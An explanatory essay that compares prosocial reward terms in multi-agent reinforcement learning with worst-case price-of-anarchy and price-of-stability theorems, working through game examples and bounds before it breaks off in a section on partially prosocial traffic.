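# Should interacting AI agents be given prosocial reward terms? Price-of-anarchy theorems against learning experiments

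## What prosocial reward terms are, and the two kinds of failure they are meant to fix

When several AI agents act in the same environment, each agent's actions affect what the others receive. A delivery robot that stops in an aisle, for example, delays the robots behind it. By default, an agent's reward depends only on what happens to that agent. A prosocial reward term is any part of the reward that depends on what other agents receive. Behavioural economists and social psychologists developed such terms to describe how people behave in laboratory games. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, now add these terms to artificial agents' rewards to get the agents to cooperate.

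Two bodies of research seem to disagree about whether prosocial reward terms work. The learning experiments mostly favour them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, found that agents with a penalty for unequal rewards cooperated in simulated games where ordinary learners failed to. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, review the three best-known kinds of term and take it as established that each increases cooperation. But in algorithmic game theory, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, proved that in some classes of game, though not in others, the worst stable outcome gets worse as the players give more weight to the group. These findings can both be true, because the theorems bound how bad a stable outcome could be,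 whereas the experiments record the outcomes that particular learners reached, and in different games.

### Games, equilibria and the price of anarchy

A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff (or a cost) for every combination of strategies. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, if no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Social welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs, and social cost is the sum of their costs. The social optimum is the combination with the highest social welfare or the lowest social cost.

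Suppose two agents each need a data link and can choose between link X, which costs 3 a day, and link Y, which costs 5. If both choose the same link they split its price evenly. (Game theorists call this a fair cost-sharing game.) Each cell gives the first agent's cost and then the second's:

| | Agent 2 on X | Agent 2 on Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 on X | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 5 |
| Agent 1 on Y | 5, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |

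The optimum is for both agents to use X, at a social cost of 3 a day. This is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to Y alone would raise its own cost from 1.5 to 5. Both using Y is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to X alone would raise its own cost from 2.5 to 3. If both agents are using Y, neither will switch, and the social cost will stay at 5 a day instead of 3.

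The price of anarchy is the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the optimum, here 5/3. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, here 1. Theorists usually state the price of anarchy for a whole class of games, as the largest ratio that any game in the class can produce. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) reports from earlier work that this number is n for fair cost-sharing games with n selfish players. With two players, the ratio reaches 2 when link Y costs 6. Each agent then pays 3 whether it stays or leaves, and the bad equilibrium would vanish if Y cost any more. A price of anarchy of 2 therefore describes the worst game in the class, and most games in the class may have much lower ratios.

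A prosocial term changes the numbers that an agent maximises without changing what anyone actually receives, so there are two payoff tables. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) takes its names for them from social psychology. The "given" matrix holds the material payoffs that the rules of the game set, and the "effective" matrix holds those payoffs after the player's preferences have transformed them. Agents respond to the effective matrix, so equilibria depend on it. The quality of an outcome depends on the given matrix, so Chen and colleagues measure every equilibrium of prosocial players by the original social cost. If outcomes were judged by the effective matrix, a designer could appear to improve them just by making the agents' rewards larger.

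### The main forms of prosocial reward

The simplest form is a weighted sum:

reward = (1 − α) × own + α × total

Here "own" is the agent's material payoff, "total" is the social welfare, and α is the prosocial weight. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 only the total matters. Since the total includes the agent's own payoff once, the formula is the same as own + α × (sum of the others' payoffs). With two agents that is own + α × other's, so at α = 0.25 the agent values a unit of the other's payoff as much as a quarter of a unit of its own. Only material payoffs enter the sum, because counting the other's prosocial satisfaction as well would make the definition circular.

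Most papers use something similar but place the weight differently, so the same number can describe very different agents. Apt and Schäfer add a multiple a of the total to the agent's own payoff, so their a = 1 corresponds to α = 1/2. They also prove that four such versions from the literature are equivalent up to a rescaling of the weight, in the sense that an optimum that is an equilibrium under one is an equilibrium under the others.

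Machine learning work more often adds the average of the others' rewards than the sum, so the equivalent α depends on the size of the group. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use own + λ × (average of the others) and describe λ = 1 as valuing one's own welfare and that of others equally. In a group of five, though, λ = 1 gives only α = 1/4, and the agents share a single goal only at λ = 4. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of simulated games for learning agents, includes reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. *SocialJax* sets s to produce particular values of α. In a two-player game, for example, keeping four fifths gives α = 1/4.

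The angle form comes from the psychology of "social value orientation", a measure of how people divide points between themselves and someone else:

reward = cos θ × own + sin θ × (average of the others)

*Role Play* (2024) uses this version for learning agents and labels 0° "individualistic" and 45° "prosocial". Between two agents, the prosocial weight is tan θ, a conversion that *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* applies to human subjects. In larger groups, the weight is tan θ divided by the number of other agents, so a "prosocial" 45° in a group of five is again α = 1/4. Past 45° in the two-agent case, the weight exceeds the 0-to-1 scale and the other's payoff counts for more than the agent's own. At 90°, the agent's own payoff does not count at all.

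McKee and colleagues use the same name and the same angles for something else. In their version the angle is a target. They compute the angle that the rewards actually form, arctan(average of the others / own), and subtract a penalty for missing the target:

reward = own − w × |target angle − actual angle|

The penalty depends only on the ratio of the rewards. An agent with a 45° target is penalized whenever its reward is higher or lower than the average of the others' rewards, and it gains nothing from the term when everyone's reward doubles. No value of α produces this behavior. Two papers that both report a social value orientation of 45° may therefore have trained their agents on quite different rewards. The SocialJax suite implements the target version.

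Inequity aversion also works on differences. Hughes and colleagues took it from the economists Fehr and Schmidt and adapted it to games that unfold over time. With n agents, an envy weight v and a guilt weight g:

reward = own − v/(n − 1) × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead) − g/(n − 1) × (sum of the amounts by which others are behind)

In a game with many time steps, agents may collect rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare decaying running totals of each agent's reward instead of the rewards at a single moment.

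For two agents, the formula gives the other agent's payoff a weight whose sign depends on who is ahead. When the agent is ahead, its reward is proportional to own + g/(1 − g) × other's, which is ordinary prosociality for any g below 1. When it is behind, the weight on the other's payoff is −v/(1 + v), so the agent gains when the other loses. That half of the formula is prosocial only in the technical sense that it depends on what others receive. Hughes and colleagues keep it because agents in their games can fine each other, and an envy term gives an agent an incentive to fine free-riders, which makes free-riding less rewarding.

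Full team reward gives every agent the total, so α = 1. The social optimum is then always an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the total above its maximum. No smaller weight guarantees this. The drawbacks of full team reward arise in learning. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that an agent cannot tell from a single shared number whether its own action or a teammate's produced the reward. An agent that does nothing useful still collects whatever the others earn, and Hughes and colleagues say this "lazy agent problem" is why simply optimising the group's reward does not work well in their setting.

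| Form | Reward | Prosocial weight α, with n agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum (Chen and colleagues) | (1 − α) × own + α × total | α |
| Added share of the total (Apt and Schäfer) | own + a × total | a / (1 + a) |
| Added average (Villin and Dimitrakakis) | own + λ × average of others | λ / (n − 1) |
| Reward exchange (Guo and colleagues) | s × own + (1 − s) × average of others | (1 − s) / (s(n − 1)) |
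| Angle (*Role Play*) | cos θ × own + sin θ × average of others | tan θ / (n − 1) |
| Target angle (McKee and colleagues) | own − w × distance from the target angle | none |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | own − envy penalty − guilt penalty | for n = 2: g / (1 − g) when ahead, −v / (1 + v) when behind |
| Full team reward | total | 1 |

### Incentive conflict: the Prisoner's Dilemma

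Groups of selfish agents can end up with a bad outcome for two different reasons, and prosocial terms act on them differently. In an incentive conflict the good outcome is not an equilibrium, because each agent gains by defecting from it. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two agents either cooperates or defects, with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
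| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent does better by defecting whatever the other does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore dominant, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It yields a welfare of 2, while mutual cooperation would yield 6. Because there is only one equilibrium, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 3.

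Now give both agents the reward own + α × other's. The agent's effective payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3α | 4α |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 + α |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3α > 4. If the other agent defects, cooperating is better when 4α > 1 + α. Both conditions reduce to α > 1/3. At exactly 1/3 the agent is indifferent. Above 1/3 cooperation is dominant, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium and the price of anarchy falls to 1.

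The two thresholds agree because, whatever the other agent does, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The prosocial weight must therefore be large enough for a gain of 3 to someone else to outweigh a loss of 1. This is the same inequality as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which an animal helps a relative when relatedness times the relative's benefit exceeds the helper's loss. Chen and colleagues cite the rule in support of their linear model.

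Apt and Schäfer turn this reasoning into a general measure. For each way in which a player could profit by leaving the optimum, they divide the player's gain by the welfare that the group loses. The largest such ratio is the smallest a at which the optimum becomes an equilibrium. (If there are several optima one takes the most favourable.) In the game above, the defector gains 1 and the group drops from 6 to 4, so a = 1/2, which converts to α = 1/3 as it should. Some of their other results, put on the α scale:

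- In a Prisoner's Dilemma with n players, where cooperating costs c and gives b to each of the others, the threshold is c / (b(n − 1)). It falls as the group grows, because each act of cooperation helps more agents. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, ten players need only α = 1/27.
- In a public goods game, where the group multiplies all contributions by c and splits the result evenly, the threshold is (n − c) / (c(n − 1)). This one rises with the size of the group, towards 1/c.
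- In some games with a continuum of choices, among them a tragedy of the commons and a standard model of competing producers, no finite a is enough. Only α = 1 makes the optimum an equilibrium.

So the prosocial weight needed depends on the game. A weight of 0.3 is far more than ten players need in the first of these games but does not help in the last.

The measure tests only whether the optimum is an equilibrium, not whether it is the only one. If the payoff for mutual defection in the table above rises from 1 to 2, the threshold weight for cooperating with a cooperator is still 1/3, but cooperating with a defector is better than defecting only if 4α > 2 + 2α, which requires α > 1. For any weight strictly between 1/3 and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria.

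Inequity aversion does this even with the original payoffs. A guilt weight g above 1/4 makes defecting against a cooperator worse than cooperating, because the defector's reward falls from 4 to 4 − 4g, which is less than 3. But mutual defection gives both agents the same payoff, so neither guilt nor envy penalises it. An agent that starts to cooperate alone gets 0 while the other gets 4, and the envy term lowers its reward further. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium under inequity aversion unless agents have some further option, such as fining each other.

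### Coordination failure: the Stag Hunt

In a coordination failure, the good outcome is an equilibrium, but the agents are in a worse one. The usual example is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, and each can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, so if both hunt stag, neither wants to stop. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing, so if both hunt hare, neither wants to switch first. They keep hunting hares because of the risk that the other won't switch, not because either is tempted to exploit the other.

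The price of stability and the price of anarchy distinguish the two failures. If a game's price of stability is above 1, it has an incentive conflict, because even its best equilibrium falls short of the optimum. If its price of stability is 1 and its price of anarchy is above 1, the problem is coordination. A game has both problems if its best equilibrium falls short of the optimum and it also has worse equilibria. In the pure coordination case, the threshold of Apt and Schäfer is 0, because the optimum is already an equilibrium for selfish agents and there is no incentive to deviate from it that a prosocial term would need to remove.

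A prosocial term can still affect the outcome of a coordination problem such as the two data links, sometimes for the worse. An agent that moves alone from link Y to X raises its own cost by 0.5 and the other agent's cost from 2.5 to 5. A prosocial agent counts the other's increase, so it has a stronger reason than a selfish agent to stay on the higher-cost link. This is the mechanism behind the rising price of anarchy in such games. Full team reward does not help either, since the lone move raises the total cost from 5 to 8. Where learning agents end up also depends on where they start. Each equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it, and a prosocial term can enlarge or shrink the good equilibrium's basin while both equilibria remain.

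Experimental papers tend to call both failures "social dilemmas". Hughes and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a game where mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection and there is greed, fear or both. "Greed" means that exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it, and "fear" means that defecting beats being exploited. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, while the Stag Hunt has only fear, but Hughes and colleagues count it as a social dilemma too. Guo and colleagues use the same conditions for SocialJax, which includes Clean Up and Coop Mining. In Clean Up, agents have to leave the apples they are eating to clean a river for everyone. In Coop Mining, an agent can dig iron alone or get a better reward for gold if others join in, which looks much more like a Stag Hunt than Clean Up does. A result about "social dilemmas" may therefore concern greed, fear or both, and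 one has to check the payoffs to find out which.

### Which agents the designer controls

The arithmetic so far assumed that every agent had the same reward. A designer who controls all the agents, such as every robot in one warehouse, can arrange that. Full team reward removes incentive conflict, but coordination failures and the difficulty of learning from a shared signal remain.

Often the designer controls only some of the agents, like the operator of a fleet of self-driving cars on roads with other traffic. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, if one agent has a prosocial weight above 1/3 and the other stays selfish, the prosocial agent cooperates and the selfish one defects. Welfare rises from 2 to 4, which is a good result for an operator who wants to raise the total. The perversity index is the total payoff or cost at the equilibrium with some prosocial agents, divided by the total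 at the all-selfish equilibrium. Here it is 2, which is an improvement because the game is about payoffs rather than costs.

A company that fields one agent among competitors will see the same result as a loss, because its agent's material payoff has fallen from 1 to 0 while the rival's has risen from 1 to 4. According to Du and colleagues, an agent among partners it has never met has to cooperate with those that reciprocate and withstand those that try to exploit it. A fixed positive α supports cooperation but doesn't protect the agent from exploitation.

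Such a company also needs to know the other agents' rewards, because all the formulas above take them as an input. Simulators provide these rewards, but outside simulation, as Mohamed and colleagues point out, cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. They propose that each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it observes the others doing. This can recover the others' rewards if all agents have the same reward function. Otherwise, the agent's prosocial term tracks the reward it would have received in their place.

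## Worst-case theorems when every agent is prosocial

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, take an ordinary game and change only what the players try to minimise. They call the result the game's altruistic extension. The players, their strategies and the material costs stay as they were, but each player now minimises

(1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost

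which is the weighted sum again, with costs in place of payoffs. The players respond to these prosocial costs, but the price of anarchy still compares outcomes by their material costs. If all n agents have the same α, adding up their prosocial costs instead would give the same ratio, because it multiplies every total by 1 − α + αn. If their weights differ, the two ratios can come apart.

Some of the results are older than this framework. The 2014 article by Chen and colleagues combines the 2011 paper with work by Chen and Kempe (2008) on traffic modelled as infinitely many tiny travellers. Caragiannis and colleagues (2010) proved two of the bounds for games with a finite number of agents. They gave weight 1 − ξ to an agent's own cost and ξ to the others' costs, so α = ξ/(1 − ξ), and ξ = 1/2 corresponds to α = 1.

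From here on, all agents share one value of α unless otherwise stated. Congestion games, the main class below, then always have an equilibrium because, as Hoefer and Skopalik (2009) point out in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, agents who take turns making moves that lower their prosocial costs must eventually run out of such moves.

### The bounds

| Class of game | Price of anarchy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
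| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic congestion, linear delays | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Fair cost sharing, n agents | n/(1 − α) | n | 2n | unbounded |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nonatomic congestion, linear delays | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Nonatomic congestion, general delays | 1/α | unbounded | 2 | 1 |
| Symmetric single-resource congestion, linear delays (pure equilibria only) | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

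In an atomic congestion game, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the links along a route, and is large enough to slow the others noticeably. The delay on a resource grows with the number of agents using it. In a nonatomic game, agents are so numerous, like cars in city traffic, that a single one has no measurable effect. A prosocial agent in a nonatomic game counts α times the delay that a little more traffic like itself would cause everyone else. The bound of 1/α holds for any delay function that makes the total delay on a resource convex in the load. In a symmetric single-resource game, every agent picks one resource from the same list, as when each computing job can run on any one of several machines.

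In fair cost sharing games, such as the example of the two data links, each extra user makes a resource cheaper for the rest, which is the opposite of congestion. Valid utility games use payoffs instead of costs. Agents choose resources, such as sites for facilities, and social welfare depends only on which resources the group covers, with diminishing returns. Each agent receives at least what its participation adds to social welfare.

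Each formula gives the exact price of anarchy for its class, so some games in the class reach it or come arbitrarily close. A higher α worsens the worst case in atomic congestion games and in cost sharing, though by very different amounts. It makes no difference in valid utility games and improves the worst case in the other classes. For example, with delays that grow as the fourth power of traffic, the nonatomic formula of Chen and colleagues gives 2.15 for selfish agents and 1.13 at α = 0.5.

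The last row of the table covers only pure equilibria, in which no agent picks its strategy at random. The proofs of the other bounds use a technique called smoothness, so those bounds also hold for looser kinds of equilibrium and for the average play of some learning agents.

### Cost sharing in full

Suppose each of n agents can use facility A, which costs 1 in total, or facility B, which costs c, where c is greater than 1. The optimum is for everyone to use A, at a total cost of 1. Now suppose that everyone is on B, paying c/n each. An agent that switches to A alone has to pay the full price of 1, so it saves c/n − 1. The others still have to pay for B, and their combined bill rises by the c/n that the agent used to contribute. A prosocial agent gives this increase a weight of α, so it stays on B as long as

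c/n − 1 ≤ α × c/n

which rearranges to c ≤ n/(1 − α). With ten selfish agents, the group can be stuck on B if it costs up to 10. At α = 0.5 the limit is 20, and at α = 0.9 it is 100. Since the optimum costs 1, these prices are also the ratios between the bad equilibrium and the optimum.

When B costs the limit of 20, for example, each of the ten agents pays 2. An agent that left would save 1, but the other nine would pay 2 more between them. At α = 0.5, that 2 counts as 1 and cancels the saving. The total would rise from 20 to 21 because the group would now be paying for both facilities. It would stay at 21 as more agents moved and fall to 1 only when the last one left B. With full team reward (α = 1), an agent considers only the total, which its lone move raises by 1 however expensive B is, so the table has no finite bound there.

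Everyone choosing B is an equilibrium only because no agent gains by being the first to move to A. Once one agent has moved, any other agent can join it and lower its own cost from 2.22 to 0.5 without changing the total, so at any α below 1 it gains by following.

The example also shows how little a bound on a class may tell a designer about one game in it. With ten agents and α = 0.5, there are three cases:

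- If B costs 10 or less, the group can be stuck there whether its members are selfish or prosocial. If B costs 3, for instance, the ratio is 3 in both cases.
- If B costs more than 10 and up to 20, prosocial agents can be stuck there and selfish agents can't.
- If B costs more than 20, neither group can be stuck there.

The prosocial term therefore does harm only in the middle range, and the price of anarchy of 20 applies at the top of that range. But there is no price of B at which selfish agents would get stuck and prosocial agents would not. With the two data links, the highest price at which the agents can get stuck on the more expensive link rises from 6 to 12 when α = 0.5.

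### Why more outcomes become stable

Chen and colleagues explain both rising bounds the same way. Because a prosocial agent takes harm to others into account, it turns down some moves that a selfish agent would make. More outcomes are therefore stable, including some bad ones.

We can see this in congestion games by putting numbers into the example they use to prove that the bound of (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) is exact. Three agents send data over six links. On each of the three slow links, a user's delay is 1.5 times the number of agents using that link, and on each of the three fast links, it equals that number. Each agent can take a short route, with one slow link and one fast link, or a long route, with two slow links and one fast link. If all three take their short routes, no two agents share a link, and each has a delay of 2.5. If all three take their long routes, every slow link carries two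 agents, and each agent has a delay of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7.

Suppose all three agents are on their long routes and one considers switching. Its short route has a slow link that both others are using and a fast link that one of them is using, so its delay would be 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. A selfish agent would switch to save 0.5. Switching would relieve the others on the two slow links the agent leaves but slow them down more on the links it joins, raising their combined delay by 1. At α = 0.5, the agent counts this increase as 0.5, which equals its own saving, so it has no reason to switch. The bad outcome is therefore an equilibrium, with a ratio of 7/2.5 = 2.8, as in the table.

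When any selfish agents in this network are on long routes, at least one of them can cut its own delay by switching to its short route, so their only pure equilibrium is the optimum. The prosocial weight creates a coordination failure that doesn't occur when the agents are selfish.

A prosocial term does not always add equilibria, however. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a weight above 1/3 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium and stops mutual defection from being one. A prosocial term makes an agent more likely to stay in a bad outcome if leaving by itself would harm the others, as in cost sharing and the six-link network, and more likely to leave if that would help them, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

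Prosocial terms can help in single-resource games. Suppose two jobs each choose between two machines. On the first machine, each job's delay equals the number of jobs there, and on the second the delay is always 2.5. If both jobs use the first machine, their total delay is 2 + 2 = 4. If one moves to the second, the total falls to 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, the optimum. A selfish job won't move, because its own delay would rise by 0.5. But the move would save the other job 1, so a job with α above 0.5 will make it, and the optimum is then the only equilibrium. At exactly 0.5 the job is indifferent, so sharing the first machine is still an equilibrium, and the ratio of its total delay to the optimum is 4/3.5 = 1.14, as in the table.

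These two jobs are also playing an atomic congestion game with linear delays, and the price of anarchy for that class of games rises with α. A prosocial weight of 0.6 therefore raises the bound for the whole class, even though it removes the only bad equilibrium of this particular game. A designer who knows which game the agents will play should rely on the result for that game rather than the bound for the class.

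Road traffic works like the machines. Suppose one road's delay equals the share of drivers who use it, and another road's delay is always 1. Selfish drivers all take the first road because its delay never exceeds 1, so the average delay is 1. The best split sends half of them each way, for an average of 0.75. Drivers with α = 0.5 add half of the delay they cause others to their own, so they treat the first road as 1.5 times as slow as it is. They stop joining it when two thirds of drivers are on it, and the average delay is 0.78. At α = 1 they split evenly. The prosocial term helps because it discourages drivers from joining the crowded road, which is the harmful act.

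### Stuck at full team reward

The price of anarchy in atomic games can be 3 even when α = 1 and every agent is trying to minimise the same total, because each agent can change only its own strategy. An equilibrium is a local optimum of the total cost, which no agent can improve by moving alone, though several moving together might. Chen and colleagues compare the price of anarchy at α = 1 to the "locality gap" of a search algorithm that changes one thing at a time and stops when no change helps.

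Nonatomic congestion games avoid this problem when the total delay on each resource is a convex function of its load. If all agents share the same α, finding an equilibrium amounts to minimising a convex function, and every local minimum of such a function is global. At α = 1, that function is the total cost, so every equilibrium is optimal. Pure equilibria at α = 1 are also optimal in symmetric single-resource games with such delays, because any job on an overloaded machine can move to any underloaded one.

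Hoefer and Skopalik observe that without this symmetry, when agents have different lists of resources to choose from, suboptimal equilibria can exist even if every agent has α = 1, delays are linear and each agent uses one resource. They find the same in symmetric games if delays level off as load increases. Concentrating the load on one resource can then produce less total delay than spreading it, but moving a single agent may not be enough to reduce the total.

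Randomisation can also undo the improvement. Suppose there are as many jobs as machines, each machine's delay equals its number of jobs, and every job picks a machine at random. With m jobs, the expected total delay is 2m − 1, compared with an optimum of m when each machine has one job. For ten jobs, the ratio is 1.9. No job can reduce its own expected delay or the expected total by choosing a particular machine, since the others are equally likely to be on any of them. Random choice is therefore an equilibrium whatever the prosocial weights are, so the weights alone cannot ensure that the jobs spread out across the machines. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefits of prosocial agents in these games appear only in pure equilibria.

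### The best equilibrium gets better

A designer who can choose where the agents start, or tell them which equilibrium to play, cares more about the best equilibrium than the worst. Because prosocial agents avoid some moves that would harm others, good outcomes can also become stable. Chen and colleagues bound the price of stability, which is the ratio of the best equilibrium's total cost to the lowest possible total cost. They prove that it is at most 2/(1 + α) in atomic congestion games with linear delays, and at most (1 − α)Hₙ + α in fair cost sharing with n agents, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. With ten agents, the cost-sharing bound falls from 2.93 at α = 0, when agents are selfish, to 1.96 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1.

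The cost-sharing proof uses a potential function, which assigns a single number to each outcome. For selfish agents, the function adds up price × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) for each facility with k users. When any agent moves, this sum changes by exactly as much as that agent's own cost. For prosocial agents, the potential is (1 − α) × this sum + α × total cost. The outcome with the lowest potential must be an equilibrium, because a move that helped any agent would lower the potential further.

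The potential of any outcome is at least its total cost and at most [(1 − α)Hₙ + α] times that cost. The equilibrium with the lowest potential has a potential no higher than the optimum's, so its total cost is at most [(1 − α)Hₙ + α] times the optimal cost.

Later work made the congestion figures exact. Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, use the fact that on a resource with linear delay, each agent adds the same amount to every other user's delay. An agent with weight α therefore acts like a selfish agent that counts every other user 1 + α times. They confirm the price of anarchy given above and show that the price of stability is (√3 + 1)/(√3 + α). They also allow negative α, which describes a spiteful agent that gains when others lose.

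| α | Worst equilibrium (price of anarchy) | Best equilibrium (price of stability) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.375 | 2.155 | 2.013 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.577 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.224 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

The two figures in each row may come from different games, but a designer still faces a choice between full team reward and mild spite. Full team reward guarantees that an optimal equilibrium exists but gives the weakest guarantee if the agents reach a different equilibrium. Kleer and Schäfer show that mild spite, at α = −0.375, gives the strongest guarantee for the worst equilibrium. But in some games, even the best equilibrium at that α has twice the optimal cost. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) uses linear programming to compute the exact price of anarchy for 20 agents at every α between −1 and 1, and its results match the earlier exact values where those apply.

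*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) describes the rise in the price of anarchy as compensated by a slightly larger fall in the price of stability. As α goes from 0 to 1, the price of anarchy rises by 0.5 and the price of stability falls by 0.577. But these changes offset each other only if the best and worst equilibria are about equally likely, and the theorems do not give those probabilities.

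The same work finds that agents can be too concerned for others. If they ignore their own costs and minimise only the costs of others, the price of stability is unbounded, so even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. This is the 90° setting of the angle form, well outside the range of α from 0 to 1. Kleer and Schäfer's price of anarchy also keeps growing beyond that range. It is 2 + α for any α of 1 or more, so agents that give others' costs twice the weight of their own can end up at four times the optimal cost.

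Chen and colleagues also report a result by Milchtaich (2012) that seems to contradict the rising price of anarchy. He shows that a group's material payoff can fall as its members become more altruistic only if the equilibria are unstable. Unless the comparison follows one equilibrium as α changes, "stable" has to mean more than that each agent would lose by moving alone. In the cost-sharing game with ten agents and a price of 15 for B, everyone choosing A is an equilibrium for selfish agents, and everyone choosing B is an equilibrium at α = 0.5. In both, any agent that moved alone would strictly lower its own reward, yet the second costs 15 times as much as the first. Milchtaich's result therefore does not rule out a prosocial group settling in a bad equilibrium that a selfish group would have left.

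### Games in which altruism does no harm

Valid utility games have a price of anarchy of 2 at every α, and a small example from Chen and colleagues shows how a prosocial term can have no effect. There are two sites, and welfare is the number of sites that the agents cover. Agent 1 can take either site and always receives 1. Agent 2 can take site 1 or do nothing, and receives 1 only if it takes site 1 while agent 1 is at site 2. Suppose agent 1 is at site 1 and agent 2 is doing nothing. If only agent 1 moves, to site 2, its payoff and the total both stay at 1. If only agent 2 moves, to site 1, its payoff stays at 0 and the total stays at 1. Welfare rises to 2 only if both move, and no value of α gives either agent a reason to move first.

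Chen and colleagues left open what makes a class of games immune to altruism in this way. Rahn and Schäfer (2013), in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, offer a partial answer. They define a social contribution game as one in which each agent's cost equals the amount by which its presence raises the total cost, so that its cost already includes all the harm it does. The rest of the total cost is what the group would have had without the agent, and the agent cannot affect it by changing its strategy. The prosocial term therefore adds a constant to the agent's cost, and the equilibria are the same for every α, even a negative one.

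Most games are not like this. In a congestion game, for instance, an agent bears its own delay but not the delay it causes others. Rahn and Schäfer show that social contribution games can still be used to bound the price of anarchy when each agent's cost is no more than its contribution to the total. They replace every cost with the corresponding contribution and bound the price of anarchy of the new game by a smoothness argument. That bound also holds for the original game at every α from 0 to 1, even if the agents have different weights.

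For valid utility games, the replacement produces another valid utility game, so the bound remains 2. The bound is also 2 for second-price auctions in which nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. When jobs choose among identical machines and the social cost is the sum of their completion times, the bound for prosocial jobs is again 2. Selfish jobs have a better guarantee here, 3/2 − 1/(2m) with m machines, so the method limits the harm a prosocial term can do but doesn't rule it out.

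Most of these bounds also cover a "friendship" model, in which an agent can give a different weight between 0 and 1 to each of the others. In congestion games with linear delays, the price of anarchy under friendship is 17/3 (about 5.67), compared with 2.5 for selfish agents and 3 when every agent has equal concern for all (α = 1). In the games that approach this ratio, each agent cares about exactly those agents it would slow down by moving to its place in the optimum. It gives no weight to the agents it currently shares a resource with, who would benefit if it left. The prosocial term therefore discourages the agent from leaving the bad outcome, because it counts the harm to others but not the benefit.

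Scheduling games show what happens when agents care about the wrong things. Each agent is a job, jobs differ in importance, and the social cost weights each job's completion time by its importance. Processing times can depend on the machine, and each machine runs its jobs in increasing order of the ratio of processing time to importance. The price of anarchy for selfish jobs is 4. Rahn and Schäfer prove that friendship leaves it at 4 if, on every machine, each job is at least as important as the jobs that run before it. Under this condition, an agent can delay only jobs that are at least as important as itself, so only those jobs' delays might affect its choice.

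Without that condition, no bound exists. Suppose ten machines must run ten important jobs and 90 jobs of zero importance, each taking one hour. The important jobs' prosocial terms cover the unimportant jobs but not each other. Put all the important jobs on one machine and ten unimportant jobs on each of the other nine. The last important job finishes after ten hours. If it moved to another machine, it would run first and finish nine hours sooner, but it would delay ten unimportant jobs by an hour each, so it stays. The important jobs finish after 1, 2, …, 10 hours, for a social cost of 55, whereas with one important job on each machine the social cost would be 10. With more machines and proportionally more jobs, the ratio grows without limit. The prosocial term keeps the important jobs waiting to avoid delaying jobs that do not count towards the social cost.

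## Worst-case theorems when only some agents are prosocial

A company can set the rewards of its own vehicles or software agents, but not those of competitors' agents or the public, so its prosocial agents will usually share their environment with selfish ones. In road traffic, the equilibrium is optimal when every driver has a prosocial weight of 1, but when only some drivers do, the total delay can be higher than if every driver were selfish.

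The perversity index from the first section measures this loss. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) divides the total delay with prosocial drivers by the total delay without them and takes the highest ratio across a class of games. An index of 1 means that prosocial drivers never do harm, and an index of 1.5 means that they can raise the total delay by half. Papers about payoffs use the same fraction with welfare in place of delay, so an index below 1 means harm, as in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024).

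### How a prosocial fleet can slow traffic

Brown's drivers are either selfish or fully prosocial (α = 1), and each is too small to affect traffic alone. The networks are series-parallel, meaning that one can build them by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. The two types of driver may have access to different paths. If delays are polynomials of degree p in the amount of traffic, the perversity index is

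1 + p × (the share of traffic in the smaller of the two groups)

The index is 1 when either group is absent and peaks at 1 + p/2 when the groups are equal.

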